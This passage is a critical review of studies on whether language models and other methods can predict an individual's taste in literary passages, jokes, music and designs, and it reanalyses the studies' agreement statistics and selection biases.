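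*Rethinking Personalized Aesthetics Assessment* argues that first training a model on collective preferences, as Abe and colleagues did, creates conflicts when the model later has to predict one person's preferences. These conflicts would matter most for people with unusual taste, whose own ratings have to outweigh what the model learned from everyone else.

### Sixty readers and two thousand pairs of passages

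*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025), a study of 60 readers, is the closest test for stories. Most of the researchers work for Midjourney, the image-generation company, which also supported the study. They hired readers online in English-speaking countries and recorded their stated preferences by asking about their reading habits, reasons for reading, favorite genres, and how much they value qualities such as rich language or a surprising plot.

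Each reader then saw 100 pairs of passages, each about 150 words, and chose the one they preferred or answered "unsure". These choices are their revealed preferences. The passages came from old novels, modern fiction, poems, amateur stories posted online, and stories by professional writers. Three readers judged each of the 2,000 pairs, and in 600 pairs a language model had written one of the passages.

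The readers agreed with one another very little. Chung and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which compares how often people agree with how often they would agree by chance:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if people always agree and 0 if they agree as often as they would by chance. It averaged 0.14 across the groups of three readers and ranged from −0.02 to 0.38. If readers rarely chose "unsure" and picked the first and second passages equally often, chance agreement would be 50 percent, and a kappa of 0.14 would mean that two readers chose the same passage in about 57 percent of pairs.

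Agreement of 57 percent between two readers limits how well general knowledge of readers can predict an individual's choices. If readers were unanimous about 14 percent of the pairs and evenly divided on the rest, a model that always picked the passage most readers prefer would predict an individual's choices correctly 57 percent of the time. If every pair divided readers 69 to 31, it would be right 69 percent of the time. Both cases produce the same 57 percent agreement, so the model's actual accuracy should be between 57 and 69 percent.

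### Predicting which passage a reader prefers

The table shows how often different methods correctly predicted a reader's choice. Chung and colleagues prompted two models, OpenAI's o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and Claude Sonnet 4 did no better than o4-mini.

| Information about the reader | Method | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Five choices | Prompted models | 55–56% |
| Survey answers | Prompted o4-mini | 61.4% |
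| Survey answers and five choices | Prompted o4-mini | 59.2% |
| A written profile based on 90 choices | Prompted o4-mini | 61.4% |
| 90 choices | Logistic regression | 62.4% |
| 90 choices | Neural network | 71.2% |
| 90 choices | Fine-tuned small language model | 75.8% |

Given five of the reader's choices as examples, the prompted models correctly predicted the reader's choice in 55 to 56 percent of pairs. This is no better than using another reader's choice as the prediction, which would be right in about 57 percent.

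The examples may even have made the models' predictions worse. When Chung and colleagues asked o4-mini which passage people in general would prefer, without telling it about any reader, its answer matched the majority of the three readers about as often as their best trained model did, which was 67.7 percent of the time. They didn't compare these answers with individual readers' choices, but we can estimate how often the two would match. If two readers agree on 57 percent of pairs, a reader should be in the majority of their group of three about 79 percent of the time. A model that matches the majority on 68 percent of pairs should then match an individual reader on about 60 percent.

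If that estimate is right, o4-mini's 61.4 percent accuracy with survey answers is hardly better than it could have managed knowing nothing about the reader. The written profile based on 90 choices did no better than the survey answers. Each profile may have improved predictions by a point or two, or not at all.

### How the best score was chosen

The small language model's 75.8 percent accuracy looks much more impressive, but Chung and colleagues used the test choices to select which results to keep. For each reader, they trained the model on 90 choices and tested it on the other ten, repeating this until every choice had been tested once. Each time, the model went through the 90 training choices ten times. The researchers tested it after each pass and kept the result from the pass with the highest test accuracy.

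This makes the model look better than it is, because chance helps decide which pass does best. If the model had learned nothing and guessed at random after each of ten passes, its best score on ten pairs would average 74 percent. The true inflation must be smaller, because the model changes only partly between passes and successive results therefore resemble each other. But even with only three independent sets of guesses, the best score would average 63 percent.

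The neural network's score of 71.2 percent has the same problem, because the researchers again selected its best test result. The network learned from numbers representing the meaning and style of the passages. Logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, learned from the same numbers and scored 62.4 percent without that selection. This is probably the safest estimate of how well a model can predict a reader's preferences from 90 choices, though the more flexible methods may really be more accurate.

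Selection may also explain why the small language model seemed to reach about 70 percent accuracy after training on only 15 choices, which Chung and colleagues take as a sign that a few choices are enough. They also found that the majority's preferences were harder to predict than an individual's, with a best accuracy of 67.7 percent. But each test set in that analysis contained 200 pairs instead of ten, so picking the best pass raised the score less by chance. The researchers could remove the problem by using some of the 90 training choices to pick the best pass and testing the chosen model only once.

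None of the readers judged the same pairs twice, so it isn't known how predictable their choices were. If readers repeated 75 percent of their choices, a model that knew their stable taste perfectly would be right between 75 and 85 percent of the time. Its accuracy would be 75 percent if they were certain about half the pairs and guessed on the rest, and 85 percent if they were equally unsure about every pair.

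Some of the predictable differences may also have little to do with literary taste. Model-written passages appeared in almost a third of the pairs, and all but six readers chose them more often than the human-written ones. A model predicting readers' choices could therefore gain accuracy by recognizing machine-written prose.

### Why stated taste helped so little

Chung and colleagues used the survey answers in several other ways, with no more success. When they trained the small language model on all the readers together and included their survey answers, it correctly predicted only 54.4 percent of further choices by the same readers and 52.2 percent of choices by readers who were not in the training data.

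The best method for predicting new readers' choices between passages was right 63.4 percent of the time. It learned a general formula from all the readers, then adjusted it slightly using each reader's survey answers. Chung and colleagues call this success surprising, but they don't report how accurate the formula was without the adjustments. Shared taste alone could account for most of the 63.4 percent. The training data probably also included other readers' choices on the same pairs of passages.

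Stated and revealed preferences were somewhat related. In one group of nine readers whose choices followed similar patterns, everyone had said they enjoy crime, mystery or thrillers, and they tended to choose more suspenseful passages. But many answers were too common to distinguish readers from one another. In four of the groups, for example, most readers said they read to expand their view of the world.

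The test also made it hard to predict readers' choices from their stated tastes. Someone may love detective novels for their plots, which a 150-word passage can't show. Most of the pairs were random, so many offered a choice between two kinds of writing the reader had never mentioned. Genre preferences might help much more in predicting which of two whole novels a person will finish, but we can't tell from this study. Chung and colleagues say it doesn't cover qualities found only in longer texts.

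A description of a person may improve predictions for a reason other than the intended one. Chung and colleagues mention an experiment in which Orlikowski and colleagues trained language models to predict how particular people would label texts. Demographic facts helped, but mostly because they let the models recognize individuals in the training data, rather than learn how answers differ between groups. Recognizing those individuals wouldn't help predict the responses of a new reader who happened to have the same age, sex and education as one of them.

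### What ratings contain that a description leaves out

A person's ratings show how they use the scale. Someone who says they love mountain landscapes may give a good one a 3.5 or a 5, and only their other ratings show which is more likely. This probably explains part of the image network's success with photographs. Readers who chose between pairs of passages used no scale, so their choices lacked this information. That may be one reason 90 choices improved predictions so little beyond what a model could guess about readers in general.

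Ratings also show how much each quality matters when several conflict. A reader may value both original style and a gripping plot, but their choice between a passage with one and a passage with the other shows which they prefer. Few people could say exactly how they weigh the two, and a survey that asks them to rate each quality's importance separately doesn't measure this.

Learning one person's taste from their choices takes many choices. Accuracy in Chung and colleagues' study improved most between 15 and 30 choices but was still rising at 90. For pictures, Abe and colleagues cite a recommendation to collect more than 100 ratings per person. People can rate a photograph in seconds, but most readers would need weeks to get through a hundred short stories, so a studio would have to combine a few ratings from each reader with patterns learned from many others, as entrants in the Netflix contest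 did.

Neither study shows how much individual taste this would capture. A studio could find out by having the same readers rate a set of unpublished stories and predicting each rating in three ways. The first prediction would use only the other readers' average, adjusted for how generously the reader usually rates. The second would add the reader's description of their taste, and the third would add their ratings of earlier stories instead. Having some readers rate a few of the stories again a month later would show how much of the remaining error is noise.

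## Model and human choices in humor, music and visual design

Most studies that compare models with people on humor, music and design measure how well a model's choices match those of an audience or of another model. Two studies instead try to predict one person's taste, an older one on which words people find funny and one on listening histories.

### The funniest of ten cards

In the party game *Cards Against Humanity*, players complete the sentence on a black card with the funniest phrase from their white cards. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 4,947 rounds that people had played online for fun, with one player choosing from ten white cards in each round. Each model played every round twice, with the white cards shuffled each time, for a total of 9,894 rounds per model. The researchers asked for the funniest card without describing the player,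 so the models weren't simulating any particular person.

| Comparison | Same card chosen |
|---|---|
| Random choice and the player | 10% |
| A model and the player | 13–18% |
| The white card most popular in other rounds and the player | 19.1% |
| Two different models | 21–45% |
| The same model on both attempts | 50–63% |

Claude Opus 4.5 matched the players' choices more often than the other models did, but slightly less often than the popularity method, which ignores the black card. That method had an advantage, because it learned from 84,110 other rounds which white cards people tend to pick.

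A match rate of 13 to 18 percent sounds poor, but we don't know how often two people would choose the same card, because only one person played each round. We can estimate a limit. If p₁ to p₁₀ are the shares of players who would pick each card in a round, then

chance that two players agree = p₁² + p₂² + … + p₁₀²

The chance that two players pick the same card can't be larger than the share of players who would pick the most popular card. If that share averages 20 percent, two players agree in 11 to 20 percent of rounds, so the models may match a player about as often as another player would. The true share for the most popular card could be higher, since the popularity method ignores how well the two cards fit together. But a statistical model that also used the text of both cards reached only 19.8 percent.

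Fettach and colleagues emphasize that models agree with one another much more than with people, and suggest that the models share a sense of humor that differs from ours. The higher agreement alone doesn't show this. Two models that always picked the card most popular with players would agree with each other every time, but would match individual players in only about 20 percent of rounds.

The models' card choices are better evidence. Four of the five models picked cards about bodily functions in 31 to 40 percent of rounds, while people picked them in 21 percent. All five chose cards on politics and society about half as often as people did, perhaps because developers train models to avoid offense.

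A card's position also affected the models' choices. DeepSeek-V3.2 favored the third card, and Grok 4 favored the last. A statistical model using only each white card's topics and position predicted Grok 4's choice in 36 percent of rounds and GPT-5.2's in 17 percent. People may favor certain positions too, but the data don't include the order in which they saw the cards.

The models' match rates didn't differ clearly between demographic groups, though the sample was too small to rule out modest differences. The sample included 824 identifiable players with about three rounds each, and three rounds are far too few to learn anyone's sense of humor. But some players had reported their gender, race, politics and country, so researchers could add these facts to the prompt and see whether the models matched those players more often.

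### Learning what an audience finds funny

People often disagree about jokes even when choosing between only two. In *HumorGen* (2026), three people compared 60 pairs of jokes and agreed on 31.7 percent of them. If this means that all three chose the same joke, random choices would have produced agreement on 25 percent. A model acting as judge matched the human consensus on 58.3 percent of pairs.

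Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, describe a system designed to learn an audience's preferences. They built it for a contest in which programs wrote jokes on request, for example about a news headline, and human judges compared the results. For each request, the system generated 50 jokes and submitted the one it predicted people would like best. It came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish.

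To build the predictor, the researchers had a language model describe how the two jokes in each pair differed, across many pairs. They reduced these descriptions to 17 features, such as wordplay, exaggeration and dark humor. For a new pair, a language model judges which joke has more of each feature, and a regression fitted to human choices weighs the features. The table shows how often the predictor picked the preferred joke. Guessing would be right half the time.

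| Learned from | Tested on Reddit votes | Tested on paid assessors | Tested on Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit votes | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Paid assessors | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena, a joke-comparison website | 61% | 61% | 77% |

The system learned almost nothing from Reddit that was useful for the other two audiences, so a studio would be unwise to assume that a predictor trained on one audience will work for another. Reddit votes also depend partly on how many people saw a joke, which may have made them easier to predict for reasons that have little to do with humor.

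The researchers also asked a language model directly which of two jokes was better, without the 17 features. It was right only 32 to 41 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Some of the errors may have been failures to choose either joke, so it is hard to say how much the features improved on the language model's own judgment.

This system predicts the taste of a group. Its predictor pools all 2,543 comparisons in the Humor Arena data, which come from 391 sessions, or about 6.5 comparisons per session. *Crowd Score* (Góes, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) tested an earlier method on 52 jokes. That method gives a model four personalities, each with a different type of humor, and adds up their votes. The personalities represent psychological types rather than actual people.

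### When one model predicts another

*Cross-Model Humor Preference Modeling with Cards Against Humanity* (Winter and Lakhany, 2026) replaces the person whose taste is being predicted with a second model.

Claude Opus 4.5 had to predict which of two white cards from the game's family edition GPT-4o would pick as funnier. The researchers kept only cases in which the two models picked opposite cards every time they were asked. This left 244 cases, with 97 available as examples and 147 for testing.

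| What Claude received | Correct predictions of GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|
| A request for its own favorite | 0.7% |
| An instruction to predict the judge's choice | 19.0% |
| The same, with the judge named as GPT-4o | 25.9% |
| GPT-4o's choices in the 97 examples | 72.8% |
| Those choices with GPT-4o's reasons | 82.3% |

Winter and Lakhany report 82 percent accuracy for an individual judge's taste, but the judges were models, and the study excluded every case in which either model gave inconsistent answers, so the target contained almost no noise. The same accuracy would be impressive for a human judge, because people change their minds about close decisions and a simulation of a person has to handle those decisions too.

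The two models disagreed in every selected case, so Claude could have scored 99.3 percent by always naming the card it found less funny. The 97 examples followed the same rule, so Claude may have learned, at least in part, to reverse its own preference instead of learning what GPT-4o likes. Reversing its preference would fail with a human judge who sometimes agreed with Claude.

The test also reused the same 32 white cards. Each appeared about six times in the examples, so Claude could have learned which cards GPT-4o usually picks. A studio, however, needs predictions about stories its readers have never seen.

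GPT-4o's reasons raised accuracy by nearly ten points, whereas the interviews about photographs in Abe and colleagues' study hardly helped. This may be because the models had to write out their reasoning before choosing, so the reasons may have influenced the choice, but people often laugh first and look for an explanation afterwards.

### Testing one person's sense of humor

*Humor in Word Embeddings* (2019) represents each word as a list of numbers that reflects how people use it, and a person's sense of humor as the average of the lists for the words they find funny. It also proposes a good test of individual humor. The test takes two people who rated the same two words, where each gave the top rating to the word the other gave the bottom rating. The program has to work out who liked which word from their ratings of other words.

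Each word has one admirer and each person likes one word, so a correct answer depends on the person-by-item signal rather than a word's general popularity or a person's generosity as a rater. The test uses only extreme disagreements, which makes it easier than ordinary prediction in one respect, and a single funny word is much simpler than a joke. But researchers could use the same design with jokes and a current language model.

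*SimBench* (2025), a collection of tests for simulations of human behavior, includes 136 jokes from Jester, a University of California, Berkeley website that recommended jokes to visitors based on their ratings. The jokes have an average of 779 ratings each from a total of 7,669 people, or about 14 ratings per person. However, the prompt describes the person being simulated only as a Jester user, and the test doesn't divide the real users into groups. It can therefore show whether a model predicts the spread of ratings for a joke, but not whether it predicts which people found the joke funny.

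### Profiles of 64 listeners

*Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, a study at Deezer, used models to describe real individuals, not to answer as them. Each of three models wrote four profiles of every participant, using 15 tracks the person had played often over periods ranging from the last month to the last year. Participants rated their own 12 profiles and five profiles of other people from 1 to 7, without knowing which were their own.

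People rated their own profiles higher than other people's, which the researchers show in a chart without stating the average scores. The profiles therefore contained some information about individual taste, but the comparison was fairly easy because the false profiles came from randomly chosen colleagues. Telling apart two people who both listen mostly to French rap would be harder.

The choice of model affected the ratings, while the period covered made no significant difference. Llama 3.2 received the highest ratings, perhaps because it often named artists despite an instruction not to focus on them, and people easily recognize artists they listen to. One participant rated a Gemini profile 7 out of 7 and the other two models' profiles 4, although all three were based on the same tracks.

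People with narrow tastes gave their profiles higher ratings, probably because 15 tracks represent their taste well. Ratings were lower for profiles with more rap and higher for those with more metal, even after the researchers adjusted for age, breadth of taste and the genres each person usually played. With only 64 people, these adjustments are uncertain. These genre differences could also come from the track information, which sometimes listed the wrong genre or none.

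The researchers then used each profile to search for ten tracks the person had played among 1,000 they hadn't. Profiles that people rated highly worked only slightly better, and DeepSeek's worked no better. Some participants complained that a profile left out a genre they loved or described one they didn't care about.

### Scores and rankings for music

Some programs learn from human ratings to score recordings, without simulating a listener. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Aesthetics to Human Preferences*, compared the scores of one such program, which Meta had trained on the judgments of 158 raters, with people's choices between pairs of computer-generated clips. People had chosen the more musical clip in 2,049 pairs. The program's score for how useful the content was matched those choices most often, 62.3 percent of the time. Its score for enjoyment matched them 60.4 percent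 of the time, and its score for complexity did no better than guessing.

Zhang and colleagues call this very poor agreement, but whether it is poor depends on how often two listeners would choose the same clip. Two readers agreed about 57 percent of the time in Chung and colleagues' study of literary passages. If listeners disagree as much, 62 percent may be close to the best possible result for a program that, like this one, gives a clip the same score for every listener. Because the program scores clips this way, these results concern average taste.

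In *Understanding Machine Taste*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured how much models agree about Korean pop music. They prompted each model to act as an experienced critic and devoted fan of the group in question, a type of person rather than a real individual. Six audio models compared songs by each of 14 girl groups, and 28 video models compared the groups' music videos with the sound removed.

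The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. It ranged from 0.14 to 0.43 for songs and from 0.47 to 0.77 for videos. W tends to be higher when there are fewer rankings, so we should convert it to the average correlation between two models' rankings. With m models,

average correlation = (m · W − 1) / (m − 1)

The values range from −0.04 to 0.31 for songs and from 0.45 to 0.76 for videos, so the contrast is larger than it first appears. One audio model ranked the song "Hold On Tight" second of 30, while two others ranked it last. Models' preferences for songs were also almost unrelated to their preferences for the matching videos, with an average correlation of 0.06.

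The models' greater agreement about videos doesn't show that they judge them accurately. Many of the 28 were different sizes of the same model, and the songs had a different set of judges, so the contrast may come from the models rather than the difference between sound and pictures. The only comparison with people used YouTube views about a week after release, for three of the groups. The correlations were 0.36, 0.41 and 0.66, and only the highest stayed statistically significant after correcting for testing several groups. Views also depend on advertising and the size of a group's fan base at the time, so the comparison is weak evidence even about average taste.

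### Choosing between designs

Companies often show people several versions of a web page, illustration or slogan and ask which they prefer. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, collected 29 such tests run by different organizations, with 2,073 participants and 78 choices between designs. They showed the same designs to GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2. All three researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, whose platform for research with real users supplied the data, so they have an interest in the result.

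In the main version, the prompt described the participants as a group, including their ages, education and personalities, and the model wrote answers for 20 people at a time. GPT-4.1 picked the same winning design as the real participants in 53 percent of cases, and GPT-5.2 in 65 percent. Random guessing would probably have picked the winner about 40 percent of the time, since most choices seem to have been between two or three designs.

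Kuric and colleagues conclude that models fail to predict design preferences and that the newer model is no real improvement. The first conclusion is a little too strong, because a test with about 70 participants doesn't always identify the true favorite, so a second group of people might also have picked a different winner. Maier and colleagues allowed for this in their study of personal-care products by comparing the simulation with a repeated human survey. On the second conclusion, 78 choices are too few to tell whether the newer model's 12-point gain is real.

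Replacing the detailed group description with a generic one made almost no difference. Simulating participants one at a time, each with their own persona, made the results much worse. Simulated choices differed significantly from real ones in 91 percent of cases, up from 44 percent.

The reason was a lack of variety, which the researchers measured with normalized entropy. This is 0 if everyone picks the same design and 1 if the choices are evenly divided. It averaged 0.86 for people, 0.93 for the group simulation and 0.28 for the individual simulations. With two designs, these would be splits of about 72 to 28, 65 to 35 and 95 to 5. The model could vary its answers when it wrote 20 together, but it nearly always chose the same design when it answered for each person separately.

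Although these personas described actual participants, the researchers scored them only on the group's results. The study therefore tests how well they reproduce average taste and the spread of choices. The same data could show whether the few personas that chose differently from the rest were based on the participants who also did so.

The models' explanations were also less personal than those from people, who mentioned feelings and complained about unfamiliar words. The models' explanations included praise for buttons that looked the same in every version, and none expressed dislike of all the designs. Such explanations could mislead a design team even when the simulation correctly predicts the winning design.

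### How a model's own preferences affect a simulated person

A model can have consistent preferences even without being asked to act as a person. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of numbers, baby names and fictional cities. They presented each pair in both orders and with 50 wordings of the question. The models chose the larger number 70 to 79 percent of the time, and all five favored baby names that were popular in 2020. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever name came first 82 percent of the time.

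Preferences like these can affect a simulated person's answers. Suppose four readers choose between covers A and B. The numbers in the table are invented, and a positive number means that a reader leans towards A. The persona conveys only half of each reader's lean, and the model has its own bias of 2 towards A.

| | Real lean | Lean conveyed by persona | After adding the model's lean | Real choice | Simulated choice |
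|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | +3 | +1.5 | +3.5 | A | A |
| Reader 2 | +1 | +0.5 | +2.5 | A | A |
| Reader 3 | −1 | −0.5 | +1.5 | B | A |
| Reader 4 | −3 | −1.5 | +0.5 | B | A |

All four simulated readers choose A, although the model ranks them in the right order. The less a persona conveys about the choice, the more the answer depends on the model's own preference. This could explain why Kuric and colleagues' individual personas nearly always picked the same design, and perhaps why simulated respondents in the music survey liked so much folk and jazz.

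The experiment with GPT-4o and Claude also shows, more directly, that telling a model to predict someone else's taste doesn't remove its own. When the instructions told Claude to predict the judge's choice but gave no examples, it still named its own favorite about four times in five. That was a reasonable guess without information about the judge, and the researchers had chosen cases in which it would be wrong.

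*Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) had models and people rate answers in oogiri, a Japanese game of improvised funny replies. The models rated machine-written answers about as highly as the best human ones, while people rated them below the middle group of human answers. If a studio's simulated readers share the models' preference, they will recommend machine-written stories that real readers enjoy less.

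Combining several models may not solve the problem, because they share many of these preferences. A preference that affects every persona equally is easier to correct. With ratings, a researcher can subtract the model's average for each item, which leaves the differences between simulated people. With choices, the researcher needs the probability that each simulated person picks A, because if four simulated people all answer "A", there are no differences to recover.

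Neither correction works if the model's own preferences change from one persona to the next. Blumer and colleagues found that small changes in the wording of a question could strengthen or weaken a preference, often for no obvious reason. They didn't test personas, but a persona also changes the wording of the prompt, so two simulated readers might choose differently because of that wording rather than the people they represent. Researchers could check this by rewording each persona without changing its facts. If one simulated reader's choices varied as much across rewordings as choices varied between simulated readers, a studio could learn nothing about real readers from the differences between simulated ones.
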